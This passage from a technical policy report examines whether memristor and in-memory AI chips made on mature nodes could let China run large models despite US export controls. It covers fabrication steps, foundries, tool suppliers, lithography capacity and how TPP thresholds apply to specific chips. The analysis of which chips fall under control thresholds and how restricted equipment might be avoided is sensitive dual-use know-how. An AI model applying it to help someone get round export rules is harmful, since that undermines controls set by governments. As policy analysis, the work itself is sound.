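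None of these chips is made on a mature node. An SRAM cell at 28 nm is roughly twice the size of one at 16 nm (about 0.13 µm² against 0.07), so a 28 nm version of NorthPole would need about 115 wafers instead of 57. Research prototypes are far from this scale. The 65 nm chip from SK hynix and TetraMem has about 590,000 memristors in its nine ordinary arrays, so even at two memristors per weight, a trillion weights would take more than three million chips.

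Defects raise all of these numbers. In the simplest model, the yield is

Y = e^(−AD)

where A is the die's area and D the number of fatal defects per unit of area. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 45% of 800 mm² dies would work, and the 28 nm version of NorthPole would need about 255 wafers. A design with spare cores could rescue some of the faulty dies.

China has far more capacity than that. SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, forecast in 2024 that chipmakers in China would have capacity for 10.1 million 200 mm-equivalent wafers a month in 2025, or about 4.5 million 300 mm wafers. The total includes memory fabs and a small amount of advanced production, but most of the logic capacity is mature. One percent of the total, 45,000 wafers a month, would be enough for about 175 copies of the model a month on the 28 nm version of NorthPole, or about 80 on chips like HERMES if a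 mature fab could match its density. So the supply of mature wafers would not stop China from running a trillion-parameter model on such chips.

### From wafers to a working system

Power is a bigger obstacle. IBM's 84-card NorthPole system draws 119 watts per card. At that rate, 3,700 cards would draw about 440 kilowatts (kW), in some 230 servers and 13 racks. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kW at most. Much of the NorthPole system's power is not used for computing. DeBole and colleagues measured 615 watts for each idle server, or about 140 kW for 230 servers.

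The comparison is unfair to NorthPole if enough people use the system. By the University of Illinois' rule of thumb, a model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, or 2 trillion operations for this model. At IBM's rated 4-bit speed, 3,700 NorthPole cards could in theory produce about 730,000 tokens per second. The required number of HERMES chips could in theory produce about 7.5 million, drawing about 1.5 megawatts. No real system would get close to either figure, because the caches for that many users would fill the memory long before the arithmetic units were busy. Even so, a model this large would need so many chips that a few users could occupy only a small part of their arithmetic capacity. The single-user advantage of in-memory chips therefore does not apply at this size, and the system would need a large operator with steady demand to justify the electricity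 it uses.

Ordinary expansion slots within a server and 200-gigabit Ethernet between servers were fast enough for IBM, because little data passes between its cards. Smaller chips would need to exchange more data. If the trillion-parameter model had 60 layers, each layer would be spread across about 260 MLX300 chips, which would have to share their inputs and combine their partial results before the next layer could start. Abreu and colleagues saw efficiency drop when they went from one Loihi 2 chip to 24, so splitting layers this way could also reduce efficiency.

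The system would also need parts from other suppliers. Every NorthPole card carries an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip that handles its communication, and every server has two Intel processors and a terabyte of ordinary DRAM. The 230 servers would contain 230 terabytes of DRAM, 460 times the size of the weights. A purpose-built system could leave out much of this hardware, and none of it is as scarce as HBM. Packaging each chip would be simple, but a fab's customer would have to package, test and mount thousands of them. Analog chips would also need calibration.

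The operator must also keep thousands of cards running. If each card failed once in 50 years on average, a system of 3,700 would lose one about every five days. Each failure removes part of a layer from the model, so the operator needs spares and a quick way to load them with the right weights.

Published analog systems hold far fewer weights than a trillion-parameter model. In *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription*, Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues (2023) aimed to show that a network spread across many arrays can stay accurate. *Advanced Design for High-Performance and AI Chips* reports that their larger network had 45 million weights in more than 140 million phase-change devices on five chips, with accuracy close to that of software. A trillion-parameter model has about 22,000 times as many weights.

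### What older chips cost to make and run

The standard argument that older nodes cost too much comes from *AI Chips*, a 2020 report by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann for CSET, a Georgetown University think tank. They estimated that older AI chips cost at least ten times as much overall as state-of-the-art ones, because larger transistors use more energy. The short version, *Why AI Chips Matter*, gives the same factor for producing and operating a chip over three years. It counts 16 nm and smaller as state of the art, so the estimate applies to mature nodes but not to a 12 nm chip like NorthPole.

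Production costs alone show no such penalty. *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000* reproduces CSET's estimates for a chip that would occupy about 600 mm² at 5 nm. The last row gives newer relative prices from *Defying Moore* in *Communications of the ACM*.

| | 16/12 nm | 10 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CSET, price per wafer | $3,984 | $5,992 | $9,346 | $16,988 |
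| CSET, price per chip | $331 | $274 | $233 | $238 |
| CSET, wafer price relative to 12 nm | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.35 | 4.26 |
| *Defying Moore*, wafer price relative to 12 nm | 1.00 | | 1.69 | 2.11 |

The prices imply about 12 chips per wafer at 16/12 nm and 71 at 5 nm, so CSET was comparing chips with similar numbers of transistors. The 16/12 nm chip costs only 39% more to buy.

*Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices* (Jones, 2020) disputes CSET's wafer prices. CSET depreciated a fab's capital by about 25% of its remaining value each year, whereas TSMC depreciates equipment in equal amounts over five years. Once the equipment is fully depreciated, the cost of making a wafer falls by more than half, but foundries keep much of that saving as profit. Jones concludes that CSET's prices are too low at 90 nm and too high at 5 nm, though by less than a factor of ten. He sells competing cost models, but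 the prices in *Defying Moore* also vary less between nodes than CSET's.

Two of CSET's assumptions don't hold for in-memory chips. CSET assumed that energy costs depend on the transistors, but much of an in-memory chip's saving comes from not moving weights, which doesn't depend on the node, so the tenfold penalty should shrink. But CSET also assumed a fixed number of transistors, with memory outside the chip. In-memory chips need more silicon as the model grows, so production costs matter more than in CSET's comparison. At CSET's price for 16/12 nm, the 57 wafers of the NorthPole estimate would cost about $230,000, and 550 wafers of HERMES chips about $2.2 million, both before packaging and testing. A server with eight H100s might cost about as much as the NorthPole wafers. Neither sum would deter a government, and the running costs of a half-idle system could easily exceed both.

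Newer estimates for conventional chips are kinder to older nodes. *Defying Moore* divides a workload into the share of time limited by memory bandwidth, the share limited by computation and the share limited by latency, and estimates the gain from a newer process as

speed-up = 1 / (r_bw/s_bw + r_c/s_c + r_l/s_l)

where each r is a share and each s is how much faster that part becomes. Going from 12 nm to 3 nm makes computation 14.5 times faster, because 6.7 times as many units fit in the same area and each runs 2.165 times as fast. Memory bandwidth stays the same, because designers can attach the same HBM to an old chip. For a language model with 64% of its time limited by computation and 10% by latency, the remaining 26% gains nothing. That 26% alone caps the speed-up at 3.8, and the other two terms bring it down to 2.9. When the model's authors tested it on the step from Nvidia's 12 nm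 V100 to the 7 nm A100, it predicted a gain of 2.3 for one language model, and they measured 2.1.

A 12 nm chip could therefore be within a factor of three of a 3 nm chip if it has the same HBM, so the result is much less useful to a country that can't buy HBM. The study also covers no process older than 16 nm, and the equipment rules already target its "mature" 12 nm process.

Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* finds a larger gap between real products, with Nvidia's GB300 giving about 37 times the performance per dollar of the P100, a 16 nm GPU from 2016. If *Defying Moore* is right about the effect of the manufacturing process, most of that gain must come from better design and simpler number formats. A designer could bring many of those improvements to an older node.

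### Stacking memory in layers

A chip can store data in more than one layer. *4K-memristor analog-grade passive crossbar circuit* describes an array of about 4,000 memristors. It also discusses future models of 137 billion parameters, which would hardly fit in flat on-chip memory, and proposes making the cells smaller and stacking them vertically.

The area saved by stacking memory cells depends on the share of the chip they occupy, f. Stacking them in n layers reduces the chip's area to (1 − f) + f/n of the original. If f is one half, eight layers reduce the area by 44%. If f is a tenth, they reduce it by less than 9%, because the converters and logic still take up the same area. Chips like HERMES would have to shrink or share their converters before stacking helped much. Putting those circuits underneath the memory saves more area, but only to the extent that they fit there.

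Stacking DRAM on a processor looks more practical. DRAM of the 18 nm class stores about 0.2 gigabits per square millimetre, roughly 100 times as much as NorthPole averages over its die, so all 500 GB would fit on less than a third of a wafer. *A Super Memory Processing Unit Based on 3D Stacking and Hybrid Bonding* (Zhao, Hu and Chen, 2026) proposes bonding DRAM directly onto clusters of small processors, with eight banks supplying 2 terabytes a second in total, somewhat less than an H100 gets from its HBM. A single unit would need a quarter of a second to read 500 GB once, so a large model would need many units in parallel. Wei Shaojun's proposal for 14 nm logic and 18 nm DRAM relies on the same kind of bonding.

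Products for small devices have begun to appear. Guangyu Xinchen, a Shanghai company, says its TC1000 series has moved past testing (Hsiao, 2026, *China-based Guangyu Xinchen says 3D-stacked edge AI chip has entered mass-production deployment*). If designs like this can be scaled up to large models, the area problem mostly disappears. But these are near-memory chips, not memristor chips, and making them requires a supplier of dense DRAM and a factory that can bond it accurately.

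### Training needs more

All these estimates are for running a finished model. Training also requires storing data such as a correction for each weight and running averages of past corrections. In a common set-up, the weights and this additional data take about 16 bytes per parameter, 32 times the size of a 4-bit weight. On-chip memory would have to grow in proportion.

Repeated writing during training could also wear out a memristor chip. DeBole and colleagues needed 128,000 training steps just to adapt their 8-billion-parameter model to NorthPole's lower precision. If a memristor chip changed every device at each step, using ten pulses per change, every device would receive more than a million pulses, enough to wear out some resistive devices. IBM did this training on eight H100 GPUs in about two weeks, so even a NorthPole system depended on GPUs for its model.

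### If brain-like AI needs little computing power

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, thinks a different kind of AI could be capable with much less hardware than the very large models assumed so far. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he put the chance at 75% that one high-end gaming computer of the time, with an Nvidia RTX 4090, could run a human-level AI at human speed, provided researchers had already found the right algorithm and spent a few years improving it. He argues that a computer would only have to carry out the algorithm that neurons carry out, which may be much simpler than their chemistry.

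The obvious objection is that the brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, which at 4 bits each would take up 500 terabytes, a thousand times as much as the trillion-parameter model. The RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, enough for one 4-bit number per 20,000 synapses. Byrnes can be right only if the brain uses its synapses very wastefully or most of what they store is unnecessary for intelligence. Nobody has built an AI of this kind, so there is no measurement to settle the question.

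If he is right, ordinary chips from a mature fab would be enough for human-level AI, with or without memristors. Nvidia's GTX Titan X of 2015, a 28 nm gaming GPU with flat transistors and no HBM, is rated at about 6.6 trillion 32-bit operations per second. The RTX 4090 is rated at about 83 trillion, so 13 of the older cards would match its rated speed and have more than six times its memory. Splitting the work across 13 cards would slow it somewhat, and the cards would use several times as much power, but a small company could afford them.

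## How memristor chips are made, and which fabs and tools they need

A fab starts a memristor chip by making the transistors and some of the wiring, as it would for any other chip. It then adds the memristors as thin films between two layers of wiring and completes the wiring above them. The transistors do not change, so a fab can add memristors to a process it already runs, at either a mature or a newer node.

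### From finished transistors to the first pulse

Abedin, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Material to system-level benchmarking of CMOS-integrated RRAM with ultra-fast switching*, describe a 65 nm process for resistive memory on standard 300 mm wafers. It runs in this order:

1. The fab makes the transistors. The ones that will select memristors have a thick insulating layer and withstand 3.3 volts, like those that chips use for input and output.
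2. It adds the first layer of metal wiring.
3. It forms the bottom electrodes from titanium nitride, each about 120 nm on a side.
4. It deposits the switching layer, either 6.3 nm of hafnium oxide or 7 nm of tantalum oxide.
5. It adds a few nanometres of titanium or tantalum, which pulls oxygen out of the oxide, and then a top electrode of titanium nitride.
6. It etches away the unwanted film between the memristors.
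7. It adds the second layer of wiring, which connects to the tops of the memristors and to the wiring below. The remaining layers follow.
8. A pulse of 4 volts lasting 10 milliseconds creates the first conducting filament in each device. Engineers call this step forming.

Forming affects how well the device works later. When Abedin and colleagues limited the forming current to 200 microamps instead of 500, the average number of conductance states rose from about 8 to 18 in tantalum oxide and from about 5 to 13 in hafnium oxide. The selecting transistor sets this limit, so the memory's quality depends partly on the transistor below it.

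Fabs make phase-change memory in much the same order but with different films. They deposit an alloy, usually of germanium, antimony and tellurium, on top of a narrow heater. Current through the heater melts or crystallises the alloy, so there is no filament to form.

Every step after the first layer of wiring must stay cool enough not to damage the parts already made. Abedin and colleagues worked within a limit of 430 °C. *Continuous-time digital twin with analog memristive neural ordinary differential equation solver* describes a 180 nm chip that was heated at 400 °C for half an hour to improve its tantalum-oxide memristors.

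Adding memristors takes few masks beyond the dozens that an ordinary chip at these nodes already needs. *Reflow Soldering Capability Improvement by Utilizing TaN Interfacial Layer* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) describes a 28 nm chip with a million resistive cells that took one additional mask. The mask was non-critical, meaning that it needed neither the finest resolution nor the tightest alignment. The process saved masks because the tungsten plugs that already connect transistors to the wiring also served as the cells' bottom electrodes. An earlier process cited in the paper, for a hafnium-oxide memory of the same size, took two extra masks.

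The materials are also familiar to fabs, which already use hafnium oxide in the gates of many transistors, and tantalum and titanium nitride in the wiring. TechInsights' *TSMC vs. Fujitsu* reports that tantalum oxide has better stability and endurance. The hard part is depositing a film a few nanometres thick so evenly that millions of devices behave alike.

The company that makes the transistors doesn't have to add the memristors. For NeuRRAM, a 130 nm chip described in *A compute-in-memory chip based on resistive random-access memory*, a foundry made the transistors and four layers of wiring, and a laboratory finished the chip, including the memristors. *Mosaic* describes the same division of labour between STMicroelectronics and the French institute CEA-Leti, also at 130 nm.

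In *OTTER*, Chen, Storelli and colleagues (2026) added tantalum-oxide memristors to 28 nm chips that TSMC had already completed. Their laboratory in Jülich, Germany, needed about thirty steps, all below 300 °C. It drew the patterns with an electron beam, which is far too slow for mass production. *A Rapid-prototyping CMOS-RRAM Integration Strategy* describes another laboratory method for adding memristors to completed chips, without the polishing that a production line would use. These methods make research easier, but laboratories that can finish a few chips this way are still far from a factory's output of thousands of wafers.

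### Small memristors, large cells

None of these memristors needs EUV lithography. The tungsten plugs in the 28 nm chip from Yuan and colleagues are 80 nm across, and the memristors that Chen and colleagues added are 200 nm on a side. A dry DUV machine with a resolution of 65 nm could print features of either size. The memristors are therefore easier to pattern than the finest wires on the same chip.

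The selecting transistor takes up more room than the memristor. It has to withstand the forming voltage and then carry hundreds of microamps. It also shares the voltage with the memristor when the chip lowers the memristor's conductance, an operation called a reset. Kopperberg, Wiefels and colleagues (2022), in *Endurance of 2 Mbit Based BEOL Integrated ReRAM*, describe the split with the usual formula for two resistances in series:

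V_cell = V_total × R_cell / (R_cell + R_rest)

R_cell is the resistance of the memristor, and R_rest is that of the transistor and the wiring. In the paper's example, R_rest is 3,600 ohms. If the total voltage is 2.4 volts, a memristor at 3,500 ohms gets 1.18 volts, while one at 2,500 ohms gets 0.98 volts. A drop of 0.1 volts can make a reset take ten times as long, so a drop of 0.2 volts could make it take a hundred times as long, and the pulse may end before the device has switched.

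A wider transistor has less resistance and makes resets more reliable, but it makes the small currents that set a precise conductance harder to control. Chen and colleagues therefore give each memristor two transistors. A narrow one, twice as wide as its gate is long, raises the conductance, and a wide one, ten times as wide as its gate is long, performs the reset. If the wide transistor's gate is 0.3 µm long, its channel alone covers 0.9 µm², more than 20 times the area of the memristor.

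A newer process doesn't necessarily shrink these transistors. The 28 nm chip from Chen and colleagues and the 65 nm chip from Abedin and colleagues both use 3.3-volt transistors, whose gates must be long to withstand the voltage. Using memristors that work at lower voltages does more to reduce transistor size. Yuan and colleagues made memristors that form at 2 to 3 volts and switch below 1.5 volts, so their transistors can be smaller.

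Wiring also limits how closely cells can be packed. Each cell needs a wire at either end and another for the transistor's gate. On a typical 28 nm process, the finest wires repeat about every 90 nm, so two side by side take up about 180 nm, more than twice the width of an 80 nm memristor. Finer lithography can bring the wires closer together, but their resistance then rises.

### Foundries that offer resistive or phase-change memory

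Foundries developed most of these processes to store software in microcontrollers, the small processors in appliances, cars and sensors. Yuan and colleagues explain that flash memory built into such chips becomes complex and expensive below 28 nm, and resistive memory can replace it.

TSMC has gone furthest with resistive memory. According to TechInsights' *Advanced TSMC 22ULL Embedded RRAM Chip Unveiled*, it introduced the technology at 40 nm in 2019, and its 22 nm version is in the nRF54L wireless chips that Nordic Semiconductor sells. Silicon Semiconductor's *GlobalFoundries introduces 22FDX+ RRAM technology for wireless and AI applications* describes a 22 nm version from GlobalFoundries, which planned volume production in 2026. Yole Group reports that UMC has qualified an 8-megabit block at 22 nm.

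Several other firms license their technology from Weebit Nano, an Israeli developer. Texas Instruments took a licence in December 2025, according to *Embedded RRAM*, a page on the resistive-memory news site RRAM-Info. RRAM-Info reports that by October 2026, two of Weebit's customers were testing working chips ahead of production in 2027, and the American chipmaker onsemi had begun qualifying the technology. The Korean foundry DB HiTek sent a 130 nm demonstration chip with Weebit's memory to production, according to an announcement on TechPowerUp.

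The table adds several processes known from company announcements between 2017 and 2024 (SkyWater, Samsung, SMIC and InnoStar), whose status may have changed since.

| Manufacturer | Node | Memory | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TSMC | 40 and 22 nm | resistive | 22 nm version in chips on sale |
| GlobalFoundries | 22 nm | resistive | available to designers; volume production planned for 2026 |
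| UMC | 22 nm | resistive | 8-megabit block qualified |
| DB HiTek | 130 nm | resistive, from Weebit | demonstration chip |
| SkyWater | 130 nm | resistive, from Weebit | reportedly qualified in 2023 |
| Samsung with STMicroelectronics | 18 nm | phase-change | announced in 2024, with production planned for 2025 |
| SMIC | 40 nm | resistive, from the US firm Crossbar | samples in 2017 |
| InnoStar, Shanghai | 28 and 22 nm | resistive | pilot line reportedly completed in 2022 |

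Schor (2019) reported in *Intel Expands 22FFL With Production-Ready RRAM and MRAM on FinFET* that Intel had resistive memory ready for production on a 22 nm process with fin-shaped transistors. Memristors can therefore sit above non-planar transistors as well as planar ones.

Chinese manufacturers appear to be behind in production, although Chinese laboratories are strong in research. In December 2025, TechInsights (2025) identified the first commercial chip from China with one of the newer memory types, a magnetic memory from Shanghai Siproin. TechInsights thinks SMIC probably made it. If it was the first, no Chinese resistive memory had reached the market by then. Like memristors, magnetic memory requires a fab to deposit unusual films between layers of wiring, so the chip suggests that the Chinese foundry has some of the skills needed to make memristors. But a magnetic cell normally has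 only two resistance states, which makes it a poor substitute for a memristor with many levels.

### Storage memory and analog memory

A foundry that sells resistive memory for storage can't necessarily make good analog chips. A storage cell holds one bit, so its high and low states can be far apart, and each can vary a good deal without being misread. Memory blocks such as UMC's also have circuits that correct wrong bits and replace faulty cells. An analog array adds the currents from a whole column at once, so it can't find and correct an individual wrong value before using it.

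Analog computing needs devices with many conductance levels that stay distinct over time. *All-in-One Analog AI Hardware* (2025) reports a test of hafnium-oxide devices with 35 levels. About ten minutes after programming, neighbouring levels overlapped by an average of 9.6%. After an hour, the devices had lost a little conductance on average. This loss was nearly the same at every level, which makes it easier to correct than the spread within each level.

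Chen and colleagues programmed six well-separated levels and demonstrated multiplication on a 15 × 15 array of cells. Six levels store about 2.6 bits, close to the slightly more than 2 bits per device in the 65 nm chip from SK hynix and TetraMem. TetraMem cites its own earlier demonstration of devices with thousands of levels, so the best individual devices can have hundreds of times as many levels as those in a working chip.

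Published counts of conductance levels are hard to compare because the definitions differ. Abedin and colleagues report up to 35 states for tantalum oxide and 29 for hafnium oxide, calculated by dividing the whole conductance range by the average change per pulse. This measures how gradually pulses can adjust a device during training, but it doesn't show that a circuit could tell 35 stored values apart a week later. In their training simulations, accuracy was 96.4% with tantalum oxide, 90.5% with hafnium oxide and 97% with ordinary arithmetic.

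Memristor products for analog computing lag well behind those for storage. In November 2026, Weebit began to offer researchers a kit for in-memory computing with an array of 32 × 32 cells, or 1,024 memristors, RRAM-Info reports. The storage block that UMC qualified holds 8 million bits. Volume production of resistive memory shows that a fab can make the films and connect them, but the precision that analog computing needs still has to be demonstrated at scale.

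### Failures in large arrays

Foundries rarely publish the yield of their memristor processes, and the available figures are mostly error rates from test arrays. These arrays need to be large to reveal rare failures. *Reliability Aspects of 28 nm BEOL‐Integrated Resistive Switching Random Access Memory* points out that some failures affect only a few bits per million. An array of 15 × 15 cells would almost certainly not contain one.

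Kopperberg and colleagues, some of whom work at the German chipmaker Infineon, switched a block of 2 million cells on and off about 500,000 times. Afterward, about 10 cells per million were stuck in the high-conductance state. The failures were scattered at random, and in a related test most stuck cells recovered after a few cycles. The team traces the problem to how the voltage splits between the memristor and its transistor. When they deliberately used a worse programming method, they found that, assuming a normal distribution, roughly 30 cells per million were stuck after 50,000 cycles and 230 per million after 100,000.

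Weebit Nano's *Technical Resources* reports similar results, which are the developer's own, for 28 nm arrays of a million cells. The raw error rate was close to 1 in 100,000, and a million cycles caused little loss of separation between the cells' two states.

An error-correcting code can deal with 10 bad cells per million when the chip is used for storage. In analog computing, the same error rate would put a stuck cell in about one column in 400, if each column had 256 cells. A stuck cell always conducts strongly, so it adds a large unwanted current whenever its row is active. The operator could test for such columns and avoid them, or retrain the network around them. Wear is unlikely to be the main problem for a chip that only runs a finished model. Even if the operator replaced every weight once a day for ten years, each cell would go through fewer than 4,000 cycles, though each cycle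 could take several pulses.

Heat may cause more trouble, because fixing a chip to a circuit board exposes it to about 260 °C. Yuan and colleagues heated their cells to that temperature three times, for five minutes each, and up to about 1% of the cells in the low-conductance state drifted. A thin layer of tantalum nitride almost eliminated this drift. The layer also helped cells in the high-conductance state. Without it, long programming pulses left about 40% of them unable to survive 30 hours at 150 °C, but with it only a few had failed after 277 hours.

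Those cells had only two levels. A device with 16 levels tolerates much less drift, so the maker of an analog chip would probably have to load the weights after soldering. Each finished board would then need its own programming and testing, in addition to the calibration analog chips already need.

### TetraMem's move to finer nodes

TetraMem has designed analog memristor chips for three manufacturing processes. TSMC made its MX100 at 65 nm. In May 2026, TetraMem announced that its MLX200, which TSMC makes at 22 nm, had passed initial tests and that evaluation kits would follow in the second half of the year. In October, TetraMem sent its MLX300 design to production on a 12 nm process with fin-shaped transistors, according to RRAM-Info's *Tetramem*.

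TetraMem expected mass production around the end of 2023, according to eeNews Europe's *Analog-in-memory AI processor startup uses memristors*, but nearly three years later it was still preparing to send out evaluation kits. Its 22 nm chips are also small. One has 4 megabytes of memristor memory, and Synopsys' *Leveraging In-Memory Compute Technology to Run AI at the Edge* describes it as suitable for voice and simple vision but not for large language models.

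Even if memristors work at 65 nm and don't improve much when they shrink, TetraMem has reasons to keep moving to newer processes. The digital circuits around the arrays do benefit from shrinking, and Peddie reports that the MLX300's include an ordinary vector processor. A newer process also leaves more room for memory. The MLX300's 64 million 4-bit weights take up 32 megabytes, eight times the capacity of the 4-megabyte chip, although the MLX300's die may also be larger.

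eeNews Europe reported that TetraMem claimed an efficiency of 20 trillion operations per second per watt on mature nodes and expected 100 on advanced ones. The 65 nm chip from SK hynix and TetraMem later reached 21.3 at its most efficient setting. TetraMem's target for the 12 nm chip is 50 to 80, or 2.3 to 3.8 times the 65 nm chip's result. That would be a useful gain, but smaller than the fivefold gain the company once expected.

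Commercial reasons may matter as much as physics in the choice of node. TSMC's resistive memory is already in products at 22 nm, so a start-up that chooses this node can build on a process the foundry maintains for larger customers. TetraMem hopes to supply makers of earphones and sensors, who also want radios, processors and memory on one chip, and those other parts benefit from newer nodes.

TetraMem's choice of 12 nm for the MLX300 supports the view that the leading edge keeps an advantage even for memristor chips, though the advantage looks modest. A manufacturer limited to planar transistors could still make something like the 22 nm MLX200. It could not make the MLX300 as designed, because that chip's 12 nm process uses non-planar transistors and is targeted by US equipment rules. If the best memristor chips move to 12 nm, they become much less useful for avoiding restricted equipment.

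### The tools for a mature-node memristor chip

The finest layers of a chip determine which lithography machine is needed to make it. On a memristor chip, those layers are the transistors and lower wiring. The table below gives typical industry spacings, which vary between foundries, as half-pitches so they can be compared with a machine's resolution.

| Node | Typical half-pitch of the finest wires | Machine for the finest layers |
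| --- | --- | --- |
| 65 nm | about 90 nm | dry 193 nm DUV |
| 40 nm | about 60 nm | immersion DUV |
| 28 nm | about 45 nm | immersion DUV, one exposure per layer |
| 22 nm, planar | about 43 nm | immersion DUV, one exposure per layer |

The main change in lithography equipment comes between 65 and 40 nm, where the finest wires become too narrow for a dry machine with a resolution of 65 nm and require an immersion machine. At 28 and 22 nm, a single immersion exposure is still enough for most layers, so these processes need little multipatterning. Dry machines can print the coarser layers, including the memristors, at every node.

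The next table lists the best-known suppliers of all the main tools.

| Tool | Use in a memristor chip | Main foreign makers | Chinese makers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lithography | all patterns | ASML, Nikon, Canon | SMEE, Yuliangsheng |
| Etching | transistors, wiring and the edges of memristors | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials | AMEC, Naura |
| Sputtering and chemical vapour deposition | electrodes, metal layers and insulation | Applied Materials, Lam Research | Naura, Piotech |
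| Atomic layer deposition | very thin oxides, including some switching layers | ASM International, Tokyo Electron | Piotech, SiCarrier |
| Cleaning and polishing | surfaces between steps | Screen, Applied Materials, Ebara | ACM Research (Shanghai), Hwatsing |
| Ion implantation | transistors | Applied Materials, Axcelis | Kingstone |
| Inspection and measurement | defects, thickness and alignment | KLA, Hitachi High-Tech | Skyverse |

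Chinese toolmakers are strongest in several of the steps that memristors add. The research firm TrendForce told Electronics360 in June 2026 that Chinese tools for etching, deposition and cleaning had made the most progress on the country's production lines, and that lithography remained the main bottleneck (*Export controls slowed China's chip ambitions. They didn't stop them*). How far Chinese tools had replaced foreign ones varied greatly from fab to fab. The government also requires new fabs to buy a minimum share of their equipment from Chinese suppliers as a condition of approval to build.

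Atomic layer deposition may be harder to judge. NPR's *In the shadow of U.S. export controls* reports that SiCarrier, a state-backed company, showed machines for it at a trade fair in Shenzhen in 2025. That is weak evidence that the machines would perform well in a fab, where they would have to deposit an oxide with nearly the same thickness across thousands of wafers. Some processes can sputter the switching layer instead, as Chen and colleagues did, so a weakness in this tool might not stop production.

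Chinese fabs have relied on imported lithography machines. According to the American Enterprise Institute, ASML sold about 90 of the 129 immersion machines it shipped in 2024 (70%) to Chinese buyers, worth an estimated $5 billion to $7 billion. The institute puts ASML's share of all immersion shipments at 90%.

At the institute's figure of 2.4 million exposures per machine per year, those 90 machines would provide 108 million exposures a year if they ran half the time. That would be enough for about 7 million wafers a year if a 28 nm process used immersion for 15 layers, and China already had many such machines. Memristor production at 28 nm is therefore unlikely to run short of immersion machines soon, even if sales stopped. It would still depend on ASML for maintenance and parts, and on fabs choosing to use the machines for memristors instead of conventional AI chips.

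The dependence is weaker at 65 nm. In 2024, China's industry ministry listed a domestic dry lithography machine with a resolution of 65 nm or better. If that machine works reliably in volume production, a 65 nm fab could do without ASML's machines, though it would still need good inspection and implantation tools. McGuire's estimate that 90 nm is the limit for a fab with only Chinese equipment suggests that this had not happened by late 2025.

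Several memristor chips fall within even McGuire's limit. NeuRRAM and the *Mosaic* chip both use 130 nm transistors, and the solver with tantalum-oxide memristors uses 180 nm ones. So a country cut off from every foreign toolmaker could still make analog memristor chips, if it mastered making the switching layer. But NeuRRAM holds only about 3 million memristors, so at two per weight, a trillion-parameter model would need some 650,000 NeuRRAM chips.

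## What current export rules cover

The newest American rule on AI chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It restricts data centres abroad that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, adds licence requirements for five countries, tightens the rules for foundries and repeals a worldwide licensing scheme that nobody had enforced. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) mentions no change to the performance thresholds for a single chip, so the 2023 thresholds appear to still apply.

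Those thresholds come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The related definitions have changed several times, and those used below date from 2023 to 2025, so anyone classifying a real product should check the current regulations.

### How the rules measure a chip

Finished AI chips come under entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, the American list of goods that need an export licence for some destinations. The entry's main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

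TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Datasheets count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so the advertised TOPS or TFLOPS figure is usually 2 × MacTOPS. The bit length is the length of the longer number being multiplied. If a chip supports several precisions, the highest resulting TPP is used. An A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992.

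The second measure, performance density, is the TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic dies made with non-planar transistors. Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) explains that the density test is meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match one restricted chip. It gives these thresholds:

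| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

A chip with a total processing performance (TPP) under 4,800 is exempt if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres. Most chips for sensors, earphones and cars are therefore exempt, whatever their performance density.

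Applying the formula to makers' ratings shows how far brain-inspired chips are from the thresholds. The table includes Google's first TPU, a 28 nm chip for inference, as an example of a fast planar design.

| Chip | Node | Rated speed | TPP | Performance density |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SK hynix and TetraMem, one unit | 65 nm | 0.254 TOPS at 8 bits | 2 | no non-planar die |
| SK hynix and TetraMem, ten units | 65 nm | 2.54 TOPS at 8 bits | 20 | no non-planar die |
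| GTX Titan X | 28 nm | 6.6 TFLOPS at 32 bits | 210 | no non-planar die |
| Google's first TPU | 28 nm | 92 TOPS at 8 bits | 740 | no non-planar die |
| HERMES | 14 nm | 63 TOPS at 8 bits | 500 | 3.5 |
| NorthPole | 12 nm | about 400 TOPS at 4 bits | 1,600 | 2.0 |
| A100 | 7 nm | 312 TFLOPS at 16 bits | 4,992 | 6.0 |
| H100 | 4 nm | 989 TFLOPS at 16 bits | 15,800 | 19 |

The memristor unit from SK hynix and TetraMem has a TPP of 2, based on its 8-bit inputs. The TPP would be 1 if its 4-bit weights set the bit length. About 240 of the complete chips would have a combined TPP of 4,800.

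NorthPole comes closest to the thresholds. Its TPP is right at 1,600, but its density is too low for either test that starts at that level. If IBM made it 50% faster without enlarging it, its TPP would reach 2,400 and its density 3.0, and 3A090.b would cover it. HERMES is dense enough for the last row of the thresholds table, but its TPP is too low. Four HERMES dies in one package would have a TPP of about 2,000 and would probably qualify if the maker sold them for data centres.

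Exporters need a licence for a chip that meets a threshold, and the government may grant one. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau.

### Do neuromorphic chips slip through?

Kashif and colleagues argue that policies based on FLOP thresholds, among which they include US export controls, may fail to cover powerful neuromorphic systems. Their main examples, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, are thresholds for the total computation used to train a model, whereas TPP measures how fast a chip can work. The 10²⁶ threshold came from an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

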